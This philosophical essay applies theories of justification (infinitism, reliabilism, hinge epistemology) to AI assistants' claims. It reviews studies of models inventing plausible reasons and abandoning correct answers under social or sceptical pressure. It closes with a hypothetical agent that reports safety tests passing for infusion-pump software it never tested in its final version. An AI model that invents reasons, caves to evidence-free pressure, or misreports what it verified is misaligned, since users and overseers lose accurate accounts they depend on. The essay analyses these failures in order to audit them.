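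A deeper objection is that inference only transfers justification from one claim to another. If I justify A by citing B, I have shown only that A is justified if B is. In an endless chain, every claim is justified only if the next one is, so none is ever shown to be justified unconditionally. Demircioğlu (2018), in *Epistemic infinitism and the conditional character of inferential justification*, defends this objection against Klein's version of infinitism.

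Klein replies that reasoning can create justification. When I find a reason for a claim, the claim gains a kind of support that the reason itself may not yet have. A reviewer of his chapter asked whether this holds even if the reason did not come from a reliable process and the believer has no grounds for thinking it true. Klein says that the claim still gains some support, though not enough for knowledge. This is hard to accept, because it would mean that an assistant could slightly improve the standing of its warning by inventing a study, as long as nobody had yet asked about it. Klein can say that the claim falls short of knowledge because the reason is unreliable, but that explanation depends on reliability, not on the length of the chain.

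It is also very easy to build an endless chain for a falsehood. Let P be the claim that mixing bleach and ammonia is dangerous. One could defend P as follows:

- P, because Q is true and Q implies P.
- That is so, because R is true and R implies all of the previous reason.
- That is so, because S is true and S implies all of the previous reason.

The pattern can continue indefinitely without any knowledge of chemistry. Replacing P with "the mixture is harmless" gives an equally long chain for the opposite conclusion. A greatest fixed point has the same fault, since it accepts both chains.

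Klein answers that a proper account of availability would prevent both chains from being available at once. Another infinitist, Scott Aikin, adds some foundationalist elements to the theory to rule out one of the chains. Critics respond that whatever picks out the good chain could probably support the claim without an infinite chain. This seems right about the bleach warning. If chemists have measured the gas, their measurements distinguish the true chain from the false one, and would be just as good a reason if the chain ended there.

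### Probability without a first reason

The objection that endless chains have no justification to pass along looks weaker if reasons only make claims probable. C. I. Lewis challenged Hans Reichenbach to produce an endless series of probabilities that gave a claim any probability other than zero. Reichenbach never did, but Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2011) did in *Grounds and limits*, and they later developed the idea into a book, *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg 2017).

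One of their examples is a bacterium called Barbara, who may have inherited a certain trait. Suppose that a bacterium has the trait with probability 0.9 if its mother had it, and with probability 0.2 if its mother did not. Let P₀ be the probability that Barbara has the trait, P₁ the probability that her mother had it, P₂ the probability that her grandmother had it, and so on. Her mother either had the trait or did not, so

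P₀ = 0.9P₁ + 0.2(1 − P₁) = 0.2 + 0.7P₁.

The same equation connects every generation to the one before:

Pₖ = 0.2 + 0.7Pₖ₊₁.

Only one value stays the same from each generation to the next. It satisfies x = 0.2 + 0.7x, so x = 2/3. If we subtract 2/3 from both sides of the equation for Pₖ, we get

Pₖ − 2/3 = 0.7(Pₖ₊₁ − 2/3).

Applying this n times gives

P₀ = 2/3 + 0.7ⁿ(Pₙ − 2/3).

The last term is the contribution of an ancestor n generations back. At ten generations, 0.7ⁿ is about 0.028, so Barbara's probability of having the trait reflects only about 3 per cent of the difference between that ancestor's probability and two thirds. Her probability is 0.676 if the ancestor certainly had the trait and 0.648 if the ancestor certainly lacked it. The gap between these values closes as n grows, and in an endless line P₀ is exactly two thirds, without a first ancestor to fix it.

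The ancestor's influence fades because every generation has some chance of losing the trait and some chance of gaining it. A forum post, *Conditionals All The Way Down*, explains a calculation of this kind by narrowing a range. If we know nothing about Barbara's mother, P₁ could be anything from 0 to 1, so P₀ must lie between 0.2 and 0.9. If we start with her grandmother instead, P₀ must lie between 0.34 and 0.83. Starting one generation earlier still narrows the range to between 0.438 and 0.781. Each step back shrinks the range to 70 per cent of its previous width, so the possible values of P₀ converge on two thirds.

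Barbara may have the trait even if some of her ancestors lacked it, since her line could have lost it and later regained it. Multiplying 0.9 by itself repeatedly counts only the case in which every ancestor had the trait, so the shrinking product does not show that the support dwindles to nothing.

In general, if each claim has probability α when its reason is true and a lower probability β when its reason is false, the limit is

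β / (1 − α + β).

The foundation fades more slowly when each reason makes a bigger difference. Roche's review of *Fading Foundations* uses α = 0.99 and β = 0.04, for which the limit is 0.8. In a chain of three claims, raising the probability of the last from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the first from about 0.168 to 0.890. In a chain of a hundred claims, the same change raises the first only from about 0.796 to 0.801. So a person with a finite mind can often get close to the limit with a finite chain, but the chain must be longer when each reason makes a bigger difference.

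This answers the objection about the queue, because the links together determine the probability of the first claim, and no reason at the far end has to supply it. But somebody still has to know the probabilities α and β. Atkinson and Peijnenburg raise this problem with a fairy tale in which the inherited trait is a magical power to turn a prince into a frog, and the arithmetic works just as well. They answer that only the figures for bacteria come from observation and experiment.

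Roche accepts this but points out that it assumes a lot. It shows how to get more justification out of justification one already has, but not how observation justifies anything in the first place. A foundationalist can therefore say that the foundations have moved from the end of the chain to its links. For the bleach warning, someone would have to know how often a mixture is dangerous when a poison centre says it is, and how often when the centre doesn't, which is the same question that arose about palm lines. The observed frequencies do at least prevent the trick with Q and R, because they cannot make both a claim and its denial probable.

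### Reasons on demand

A language model cannot keep giving new reasons forever, although it seems to suit infinitism because it can produce another reason whenever somebody asks. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and writes replies of up to 200 tokens, it has roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible replies. Because that number is finite, any chain of reasons the model gives must eventually stop or repeat a reason.

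No user will live long enough to see this happen, and people have finite lives too, so it isn't a serious objection to models in particular. But repetition can begin much sooner. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, so in a very long conversation it may lose the earliest reasons and offer them again as if they were new. It can also repeat a reason in different words. For example, "Poison centres warn against it" and "toxicology services advise against it" give nearly the same reason.

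A more serious problem is that models can invent reasons. In the text they learn from, people usually answer "why?" with a reason, so a model is likely to give one whether or not it has a good one. In experiments by Turpin, Michael and colleagues, models wrote plausible explanations for whichever answer a pattern in the sample questions had led them to choose. A model can also write matching chains of reasons for a claim and its denial in ordinary prose, with different details at each step, without needing the logician's trick with Q and R.

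A generated reason is therefore not necessarily an available one. For Klein, availability has an objective side and a subjective side. He suggests several ways to define the objective side, one of which requires that the reason be probable and make the claim probable. The subjective side requires that the believer be able to call on the reason. Fluency helps a model with the subjective side at most. The measured effects of chloramine on the lungs were available as a reason before the user asked, because chemists and doctors had established them. An invented study is not available, however quickly the assistant can describe it. Perhaps nobody has ever calculated how much gas two particular bottles could produce, but a model that can do the calculation correctly has those steps available, even though it generates them only when asked.

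A user could test this by asking for reasons why an obscure claim is true in one conversation and reasons why it is false in another. If the assistant argues equally well for both, its ability to give reasons is not evidence about whether the claim is true.

An assistant can also keep answering without giving any new support, by referring each question to somebody else. Atkinson and Peijnenburg tell a story about a man who believes a poisonous snake is under his bed because a neighbour told him it had escaped. The neighbour shows him a text message from the police, the head of police says he heard it from the director of the zoo, and the director says the curator of the reptile house reported it. Every reason is different, so the chain satisfies the ban on repetition, but they all depend on whether somebody saw an empty cage.

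If the curator had also heard it from someone, and that person from someone else, without end, the number of informants would not make the claim more credible. The formula gives the same result. A false rumour that a snake has escaped almost never coincides with a real escape, so β, the probability of the claim when the report behind it is false, is close to zero. With β = 0 and α = 0.9, the claim's probability approaches zero as the chain grows, and after ten steps it is only about 35 per cent of the last report's probability. Barbara's chain has a limit above zero only because a bacterium can acquire the trait without inheriting it.

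An AI assistant defers to a chain of sources when it says that poison centres report a danger, that toxicologists advise the centres, and that the toxicologists learned from textbooks. On accounts of assertion that let a speaker pass on the duty to justify a claim, someone must eventually justify it. Another informant helps only if she has evidence besides the next informant's word, such as a measurement or a patient's case.

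### What happens when people ask again

Klein expects a claim to become better justified as its defender answers more questions. Researchers have tested the simpler question of whether a model keeps its answer when someone challenges it without offering new evidence. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reports an early test, the FlipFlop experiment, on models that are now several generations old. The researchers gave a model a classification task, challenged its answer, and compared its accuracy before and after. Accuracy fell, and the most effective wording of the challenge lowered it almost three times as much as the least effective. The task mattered even more, with accuracy falling almost eight times as much on a set of legal questions as on a test of logical fallacies.

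Although every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, a challenge can still lower a model's accuracy if the model begins with many more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose that a model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and, when challenged, changes 30 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. It loses 24 right answers and gains 12, so its score drops to 68. But of the 64 answers it keeps, 56 are right, which is 87.5 per cent. In a case like this, a user should trust an answer a little more if the model keeps it after a challenge. If the model changes its answer, the first answer was still right two times out of three, so the user should not simply accept the new one.

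Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, separated two things that a challenge combines, the request to answer again and the suggestion that the first answer was wrong. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers. They then asked for a final answer, showing the model either its first answer or "xx" in its place. They also told it that another model, which they had made up and given a stated accuracy, agreed with it, disagreed, or had given an answer that they didn't show.

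| What the model learned about the other model's answer | Changed its answer when it could see its first one | Changed its answer when it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | about 12% |
| It agreed | 0% | close to 0% |
| It disagreed | 39.2% | 85.0% |

(The figure of about 12 per cent follows from the averages that Kumaran and colleagues report.)

When the model could see its first answer and received no new information, it never changed its answer, so its accuracy cannot have changed. Disagreement from another model had a much larger effect. The researchers chose questions that the first model would get right about three quarters of the time, and the other model always contradicted its first answer. If the first model switched in 85 per cent of cases, its accuracy afterwards can have been no more than about 40 per cent. Some of those switches were reasonable, since the researchers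 often described the other model as highly accurate.

Other switches were unreasonable. With two options, disagreement from a source that is right half the time is no evidence that an answer is wrong. Yet when the model couldn't see its first answer, it usually switched to such a source's answer unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. Across all the stated accuracies, disagreement lowered the model's confidence by about 2.6 times as much as Bayes's theorem requires, while agreement raised it by about 1.1 times as much. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may teach models to defer too readily, but they did not test this.

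Seeing its own answer also raised the model's confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this gave it no new information. The model wasn't blindly copying, because when the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one on an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, it corrected the error in most cases. But when they told it that the visible answer to a latitude question came from a different model, it no longer tended to stick with that answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep answers they could see.

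So if the assistant stands by its warning when a user politely asks it to reconsider, it may be doing so partly because it can still see the warning in the conversation. If it backs down when the user objects, it may have given the objection more weight than the evidence justifies. The user would learn more by asking the question again in a new conversation. When Gemma 3 could see neither its first answer nor anyone else's, its confidence had almost no overall bias.

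## Can a claim be justified with no further reason behind it?

Infinitists expect the assistant to keep giving reasons for as long as the user asks. Other philosophers think it can reach a point where no further reason is needed and the claim is still justified. Some of them say a claim can be justified by the way it came about, whether or not anyone can defend it. Others say the questioner needs grounds for the question too, or can't question anything without taking something else for granted. If any of them is right, the bleach warning could be justified even when the assistant has no more reasons to give for it.

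### A process that is usually right

Alvin Goldman set out the best-known version of reliabilism in 1979. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains, he compared poor ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking and guesswork, with good ones, such as perception, memory and sound reasoning. The poor ones often produce false beliefs and the good ones mostly produce true ones. Goldman proposed that this difference is what makes a belief justified or unjustified. He left the required share of true beliefs vague, but it must be well above half and need not be 100 per cent. His theory has two main rules:

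1. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process that doesn't start from other beliefs.
2. A belief inferred from other beliefs is justified if those beliefs are justified and the inference is conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually leads from true premises to true conclusions.

We can trace an inferred belief back through the second rule until we reach beliefs that fall under the first, and the regress ends there. This is a kind of foundationalism, but the believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable or be able to say anything about it. For reliabilists about knowledge, the regress doesn't start. Olsson points out that it arises only if knowledge requires justified belief, which they don't assume.

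It is unclear whether a language model has beliefs, but the theory can apply to the user's belief instead. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, took this approach to computer simulations. A simulation performs far too many steps for a scientist to check them all, so if she had to check every step, nobody could be justified in believing a simulation's results. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, she is justified if the simulation is reliable. Evidence of its reliability can come from testing the program, checking that small changes don't upset the results, its past successes and failures, and the knowledge of the experts who use it. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applies the view to medical AI and holds that a system's reliability can be a reason to trust it even if nobody can see how it works.

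On this view, a user is justified in believing the bleach warning if the assistant is reliable about such things, even if the assistant can't tell him where the warning came from.

### How sure the assistant sounds

An assistant can also state how confident it is, and we can check its stated confidence against its record. It is well calibrated if the percentage of its answers that are right at each level of confidence matches that level. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about household chemicals. It states 90 per cent confidence in 50 of its answers, and 45 of them are right. It states 60 per cent confidence in the other 50, and 30 of them are right. The assistant is perfectly calibrated on these questions. If only 35 of the first 50 had been right, it would have been overconfident about them.

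Some reliabilists hold that a degree of confidence is justified if a well-calibrated process produced it. The assistant's "90 per cent sure" could then be justified without any reason behind it.

Goldman saw a problem with this. Suppose a second assistant gives the same 100 answers but says that it is 75 per cent sure of each one. It is also perfectly calibrated, since 75 of the answers are right, but its confidence doesn't help the user tell the good answers from the bad. The Brier score separates the two assistants. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the first assistant scores 0.165 while the second scores 0.1875. Calibration is therefore worth having, but it isn't enough. Weng Hong Tang goes further and argues that a degree of confidence must also rest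 on some ground that makes the claim roughly that probable, which brings a kind of reason back into the theory.

Actual models have often been overconfident. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on how models respond to evidence, GPT-4o's average stated confidence on science questions was about 20 points above its accuracy when it had no evidence, and about 7 points above when it had good evidence.

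Assistants more often express doubt in words such as "probably" or "I think". People may misread these words, but a model could still use them consistently in its own way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each sentence a model wrote, they generated more answers to the same question and measured the model's confidence as the share that did not contradict the sentence. Eight out of ten gave a confidence of 0.8. They then averaged these figures over all the sentences containing a given word.

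This average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences from the same set of questions fairly well, with a typical error between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. It did worse on a different set, with errors from 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. So a user who has learned how confident an assistant is when it says "probably" on trivia questions can't assume that the word signals the same confidence on chemistry questions.

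The models also used different hedging words at fairly similar levels of confidence. For most models, the order of the words by confidence was roughly the same across tasks, but largely because the models were more confident when they didn't hedge. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between the orderings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A user should probably notice whether the assistant hedges, but not read much into which hedge it chooses. As with semantic entropy, a mistake that the model makes every time counts as high confidence.

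### Reliability that nobody has noticed

The standard objection to reliabilism is the case of Norman, a clairvoyant who has no idea that he is reliable. His belief about the President comes from a perfectly reliable process, yet many people think it is not justified.

Goldman later replied with an explanation of why people judge Norman as they do. He suggested that we keep mental lists of processes we have found reliable and unreliable, and compare new cases with them. Clairvoyance resembles the processes on the unreliable list, so we call Norman's belief unjustified even when we are told that his power works. This may explain how people judge, but it doesn't settle whether they judge correctly. Juan Comesaña instead changes the theory so that a justified belief must rest on some evidence, and forming that belief on that evidence must be a reliable process. Norman has no evidence, so his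 belief isn't justified.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, makes a similar distinction for AI. He accepts that language models can reliably pass on information, but says they lack reflective justification, which requires understanding the grounds for a claim. He thinks people who can't assess those grounds themselves should at least assess the reliability of their source. He worries that if they rely on models without doing either, fewer people will understand what everyone relies on.

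Norman's case seems to count more against an uninformed user than against the assistant. A user who trusts an assistant without knowing anything about its record is like someone who believes whatever Norman says. A user who has seen good test results has evidence that the assistant is usually right, even if he doesn't know any chemistry.

He can then ask how the testers know that their results are right, and the regress seems to start again. A reliabilist will answer that this is a different question, because whether his belief about the gas is justified depends on whether the process is reliable, not on whether anyone can prove that it is. If he wants to show somebody else that the assistant is reliable, he does need further reasons. Reliabilism therefore answers the structural regress but not the dialectical one.

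### Which record counts?

To say that a process is reliable, we have to say which process we mean. In an example by Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree nearby. He has used vision, but also vision in good light, and vision of a maple tree in good light, and each of these may have a different success rate. Epistemologists call this the generality problem.

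Suppose an assistant correctly answers 90 per cent of factual questions, 98 per cent of questions about household chemicals and 70 per cent of questions about quantities of gas. Its answer about how much chloramine a bucket would give off belongs to all three groups. If we judge the answer by the broadest group, we ignore the assistant's known weakness with quantities of gas. If we narrow the group until it contains only this answer, the success rate is either 0 or 100 per cent, and calling the answer reliable just means that it is true.

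James Beebe suggests starting with the general procedure that produced the belief and dividing its uses into groups until no further division changes the success rate. Critics object that this may fail to pick out one group or may narrow the group to the single belief in question. Comesaña replies that every theory has this problem, because every theory needs to say what a belief is based on. Goldman doubts that we need a unique answer. If Geraldine sinks more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots, her friend can tell that her method is reliable even though he can't describe it in detail.

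Beebe's method is more practical to apply to an assistant than to Smith. A tester can ask the same questions with and without search, or in another language, and see whether the success rate changes. But the questions can be divided in more ways than she can test, so she will still have to choose where to stop dividing them.

A good record can also fail to carry over to new conditions. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and discusses a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions. The program scored 0.954 on a standard measure of accuracy. When they retrained it with random labels, it was right only 48 per cent of the time, so the first result did not seem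 to be an accident of training.

Durán takes the score to mean that the program was right about 95 per cent of the time. Strictly, this measure (the area under the ROC curve) is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal, which isn't the same thing. But even if it did classify 95 per cent of each group correctly, the result would not carry over to people in the street. About four in ten of the photographs showed criminals, so roughly 93 per cent of the people it labelled criminal would be criminals. If only one person in a hundred were a criminal, the figure would be

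(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16.

Durán objects instead that nobody is justified in believing that someone is a criminal because of his face, however accurate the program is. He reconciles this with reliabilism by treating reliability as a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, rather than just a track record, and by requiring several kinds of evidence for it. One kind is technical performance. Another is sound scientific practice, as when the laws of optics give us reason to trust a microscope. The third comes from scrutiny by other people, which *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes as practices, such as expert debate and stress-testing, that keep a system's reliability open to challenge and correction.

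This is a reasonable guard against misleading test scores, but it complicates the theory, because somebody has to judge which range of cases is appropriate and whether the science is sound. Reliability can also change over time. Matthew Frise gives the example of weather forecasting, which is more reliable than it was twenty years ago. An assistant's reliability can change suddenly, because a developer may replace the model overnight, and the old record then belongs to a different process.

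### A gauge that vouches for itself

Jonathan Vogel imagines a driver called Roxanne, who believes whatever her petrol gauge shows but has never checked that the gauge is accurate. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full. She then reasons that the gauge was right, because it read "full" and the tank was full. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. If the gauge works, each of her steps uses a reliable process, so reliabilism seems to imply that her conclusion is justified, even though she has learned nothing about the gauge.

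A user would make the same mistake if he asked an assistant 100 questions, counted each answer as correct because the assistant had given it, and gave the assistant a score of 100 per cent. Asking the assistant to mark its own answers is a less obvious version of this mistake, since it may repeat the errors it made the first time.

Reliabilists point out that this problem affects any theory on which we can learn from a source without first having reason to think it reliable. If we always needed that reason first, we could hardly learn anything, because we would have to use some source to get it. Reliabilists have also tried to say what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning in particular. One suggestion is that her investigation could not have counted against the gauge. A dipstick, by contrast, could have shown that the gauge was wrong. Likewise, an assistant's answers can contribute to its record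 only if something other than the assistant determines which of them are right.

### Does the challenger need grounds too?

Reliabilists don't mind if the user keeps asking for reasons, but they deny that the warning's justification depends on the answers. Michael Williams, whose theory counts some claims as justified by default, objects to the questions themselves.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *How Can Large Language Models Advance Knowledge Justification*, summarise Williams's argument. In Agrippa's version of the debate, the defender has to keep producing good reasons, while the challenger only has to keep asking for them. Williams thinks this breaks the rules of the practice it relies on. When people ask each other for reasons, a challenge should be reasonable and not arbitrary. A sceptic who questions everything without grounds has not shown that anything lacks justification.

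Suppose the user tells the assistant that his ammonia cleaner is labelled safe to use with bleach. This is a proper challenge because it gives a reason to doubt the warning, and the assistant should address it. If he has already seen the poison centre's page and simply asks "but how do you know?" for the tenth time, Williams would say the assistant doesn't have to justify the warning any further.

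It is hard to say which claims have this default status. If the status depends on what people in a conversation happen to accept, a group who all think the mixture is harmless could treat that belief as justified by default, and Sextus's objection to assumptions returns. Williams can reply that the status is provisional, and that the group's belief would lose it as soon as one of them heard about injured cleaners. Reliabilists need a similar rule, because a reliable belief can also lose its justification. If Alice sees a red vase and a friend tells her it is a white vase under a red light, she should not go on believing it is red just because her eyesight is good.

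The same rule limits what an assistant can claim by default. Audits have found that assistants often misreport their sources, which is a reason to question any citation they give. These findings give no reason to doubt that chloramine is toxic, because plenty of evidence that does not depend on assistants supports that claim.

Wang and Lu combine Williams's argument with Brandom's idea that speakers keep score of one another's commitments, and turn it into a formula:

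s = f(c, t).

Here s is the score the challenger gives to the defence so far, t is time, and c describes the exchange between the two sides. The value of c depends on things like the defender's skill, how critical the challenger is and how much both want to agree. The defence succeeds if it gets the best score available in the time, and there is no fixed pass mark.

Wang and Lu say their model allows for all three traditional answers to the regress. A foundationalist's self-evident reason would produce the highest score, an infinitist's series of reasons would make the score keep rising, and a coherentist's claims would produce similar scores from one round to the next. To include a language model, they multiply the score by a "human-likeness" factor M between 0 and 1, which they estimate by comparing the language model's word probabilities with word frequencies in human text.

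Three arguments have been given for the view that language models can take part in such exchanges. The first is that they now imitate human language well and can handle tricky references, so they should be able to avoid many verbal traps in a debate. The second is that researchers have built formal models of human argument, in which a computer works out which arguments can be accepted together. The third is that language models learn how people use words more than what the words mean, and so suit a theory that emphasises use.

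The proposal is untested. Wang and Lu say they lack the data to make it properly quantitative, and they don't specify the function f. A formula this flexible can fit almost any theory, so its compatibility with the three traditional answers isn't strong evidence for it. The factor M is also doubtful, because a language model that matches human text perfectly will reproduce human mistakes. Most importantly, s measures how far the challenger has been persuaded, so a fluent assistant could get a high score for telling him that the mixture is harmless. The proposal may describe how people come to accept a claim, but it can't show whether they are right to accept it without some link to the truth.

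### Commitments that inquiry turns on

Wittgenstein gives a different reason for refusing some demands for justification. In *On Certainty*, he compares certain commitments to the hinges on which a door turns, because they have to stay fixed for us to question or doubt anything else. One of his examples is "I have hands." In ordinary circumstances I don't believe this on the basis of evidence, because I am at least as sure of it as of any evidence I could give.

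Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether language models have anything like this. They distinguish being certain of a claim from its being central, meaning that many other beliefs and trusted sources depend on it. Someone may be completely certain what they had for breakfast, but very little else would change if they were wrong. A hinge is the extreme case of centrality, a commitment that helps determine what counts as evidence.

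They chose five well-established propositions: that 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round, evolution is true, the Moon landings happened and Madrid is the capital of Spain. They regard the arithmetic proposition as a hinge in the strict sense and the one about Madrid as the least central of the five. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

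Each conversation began with a false statement, such as that the Earth is flat, which the model rejected. The researchers then pressed it to change its answer for up to 20 turns, and repeated this five times for each model and statement. Some of the pressure appealed to trust between the user and the model. Some of it questioned whether a system that learns from text can know anything. The rest exploited the model's earlier concessions or criticised how it argued. None of it included specific evidence against the model's answer, such as a photograph or a new measurement.

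Every model gave way to at least one challenge. The eight older models typically did so within three to eight turns, and social pressure was enough for all of them. The newer models held out longer, and some rejected the social pressure and pointed out the contradictions it was meant to exploit, but they gave way to the more philosophical challenges. They usually conceded a general point about their own knowledge, then applied it to the particular claim, and then withdrew the claim.

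Sokol and colleagues counted a model as failing if it gave up a claim in even one of the five runs, so the results don't show how often this happens. They also counted suspending judgement as giving up the claim, so a model that declined to say whether the Earth is round failed just as one that called it flat did. A model that admitted it wasn't certain but still affirmed the claim did not fail. They didn't put people through the same conversations. They also didn't test less central claims, so models might protect these five claims more than others, even if not completely.

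The paper is also inconsistent about when the conversations ended. According to the description of the methods, each run stopped when the model gave way, but according to the caption to the main results, every conversation continued for all 20 turns. Only the longer version could show whether models later returned to the true claim. And a model that says the Earth is flat may be playing along with the user. The researchers excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that models may sometimes have been pretending without saying so.

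When the newer models gave in, they accepted an inference from "I can't prove that my reasoning is sound" to "I should give up this claim". This is close to the ancient sceptic's argument, and a model that suspended judgement did what Sextus would have recommended. Reliabilists think the inference is a mistake, because a process can be reliable even if nobody can prove it without circular reasoning. Williams would add that a general doubt about knowledge gives no ground for doubting the shape of the Earth. The obvious alternative was to admit that they couldn't answer the argument and keep the claim anyway, but according to Sokol and colleagues, none of the models that gave in did this.

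### Would stubbornness be a virtue?

People often protect their deepest beliefs by making excuses or refusing to listen, and Sokol and colleagues note that the protected beliefs can be false. A model that never changed its mind would have passed their test perfectly, but it would also have defended its mistakes as firmly as its correct answers. If an assistant has learned from popular warnings that bleach and ammonia mainly produce chlorine, we want it to change its answer when a chemist shows it measurements that show otherwise.

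A model should keep a claim when the pressure against it contains no evidence and drop the claim when the pressure contains good evidence. The experiment tested only the first of these. A fuller test would challenge the same claims with and without good evidence, and include some false claims that the model treats as true. It would also use kinds of pressure that the developer had not trained the model to resist. Sokol and colleagues stress this last point because the newer models might resist only familiar tactics.

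A hinge is something that an investigation has to take for granted to get anywhere. When a chemist measures a gas, she takes for granted that the numbers on her instrument don't rearrange themselves whenever she looks away. If she seriously doubted this, no reading could settle anything, including that doubt. A claim that someone refuses to question, although he could investigate it, is a dogma rather than a hinge.

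A developer could train a model to defend any sentence, and we might not be able to tell from a single conversation whether the model was treating that sentence as a hinge or a dogma. We would learn more by looking at which of its other claims depend on the sentence. In one conversation, GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat and described a Sun that moves overhead like a lamp. A user could then ask it for the time in Sydney or the shortest flight from Chile to Australia. If it gave the usual answers, its other claims would still depend on a round Earth, whatever it had said about the Earth's shape. If it changed those answers too, it might have really given up the commitment, or it might only be good at keeping up a story.

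The bleach warning is not a hinge, however certain we are of it, because chemists can test it without giving up their trust in instruments or arithmetic. So an assistant that refused to discuss the evidence on the grounds that the danger is beyond question would be treating a true claim as a dogma.

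## What does each answer tell an auditor to check?

Chemists can test the bleach warning, but an auditor can't repeat every experiment behind an assistant's claims. She has to choose what to check, and each theory of justification suggests a different choice.

| Audit | What she examines | What she does | Main cost | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundationalist | The stopping points of the stated reasons | Lists them, finds out where each came from and whether its author was in a position to know | Reading, and getting access to records | Whether the system relied on them |
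| Coherentist | The claim's fit with the system's other claims | Asks related questions, looks for contradictions and tests whether agreeing sources make the same mistakes | Many questions, some with known answers | A mistake that all the answers share |
| Infinitist | The reasons the system gives when pressed | Asks "why?" to a depth set in advance and checks whether each reason is relevant, new and true | More reasons to check at every level | Anything the system doesn't mention |
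| Reliabilist | The record of the process behind the claim | Samples similar claims, finds the right answers elsewhere and compares them with the stated confidence | Large samples | A fault peculiar to this claim |

### The bleach warning

Suppose the assistant supports its warning with a poison centre's page, a chemical equation and "common knowledge". A foundationalist auditor checks each one separately. The centre has treated people who breathed the gas, so it was in a position to know, and its page is enough to support the warning. Finding this out takes her a few minutes. A balanced equation isn't enough by itself. "Common knowledge" has no author she can ask about, so she crosses it out. To learn whether the assistant used the centre's page, she would have to alter the page in a test copy of the system, as in the experiment with false dates.

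A coherentist auditor asks related questions in separate conversations, such as whether she can use an ammonia-based glass cleaner on a sink she has just bleached, whether the mixture is safe outdoors, and which gas it gives off. If seven out of ten answers name chloramine and three name chlorine, the answers contradict each other about the gas but not about the danger.

She may then ask a second assistant, and she needs to know how much its agreement should raise her confidence in the first one's answer. She can test this by giving both assistants 100 chemistry questions whose answers she already has. If each gets ten wrong and their mistakes are independent, they should miss about one question in common. If they miss eight in common, the second assistant's agreement adds little evidence that the first is right.

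In an infinitist audit, the auditor might ask "why?" five times and count only reasons that are relevant, new and true. The assistant replies that poison centres warn against the mixture, that hypochlorite and ammonia form chloramines, that toxicology services advise against it, that chloramines damage the lungs, and that a study of forty cleaners confirmed this. The third reason mostly repeats the first, and she can't find the study, so the assistant scores three out of five, although all five replies sounded equally good. This count is also generous, because she followed only one line of questions. If every reason had two premises and she pursued both to a depth of five, she would have 62 reasons to check.

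A reliabilist auditor ignores the assistant's reasons and collects its answers to many questions about mixing household products. She gets the correct answers from chemists and checks whether the assistant is well calibrated. The number of answers she needs depends on how rare mistakes must be. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n randomly chosen answers is (1 − e)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, she needs 299 answers without a mistake, and for a rate below 0.1 per cent she needs 2,995. Even then, the assistant could be wrong about this particular mixture.

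### A test result for the wrong version

The bleach warning is easy to audit because many people have studied the danger. An AI agent's report on work it has just done is harder to audit.

Suppose an agent has to fix a fault in the software for an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein. It edits the program, producing build 41, and runs 240 safety tests, which all pass. It then rewrites a clumsy rounding function, delivers the result as build 42, and reports that it has fixed the fault and that the software passes its safety tests. The agent has never tested build 42. The test result is genuine but applies only to build 41, just as the check on Oma's passport application applied only to the version before she edited it.

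A foundationalist auditor could proceed like this:

1. She asks what the report rests on, and learns that it rests on a test log.
2. She fetches the log from the test server, because the agent could have miscopied it. The log shows 240 passes.
3. She compares the checksum in the log with the checksum of the delivered program. (A checksum is a short code computed from a file, which almost certainly changes if the file does.) They don't match, so the log describes a different program.
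4. She reads the tests alongside the pump's safety requirements, and finds that one test checks that an alarm sounds at too high a rate but not that the pump stops.

An auditor who stopped at step 2 would have approved the report because the log and its passes were real. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, lists testing a different version among the ordinary ways that test evidence goes wrong, so human testers make this mistake too. Step 4 matters more with agents because they often write their own tests. In *Research with AI Agents*, Lotz and Wenzel (2026) say that people still have to oversee, for example, whether such a test checks the right thing. They add that the records of agents' reasoning are usually too long for anyone to review, so the auditor can't count on spotting the late edit by reading everything the agent did.

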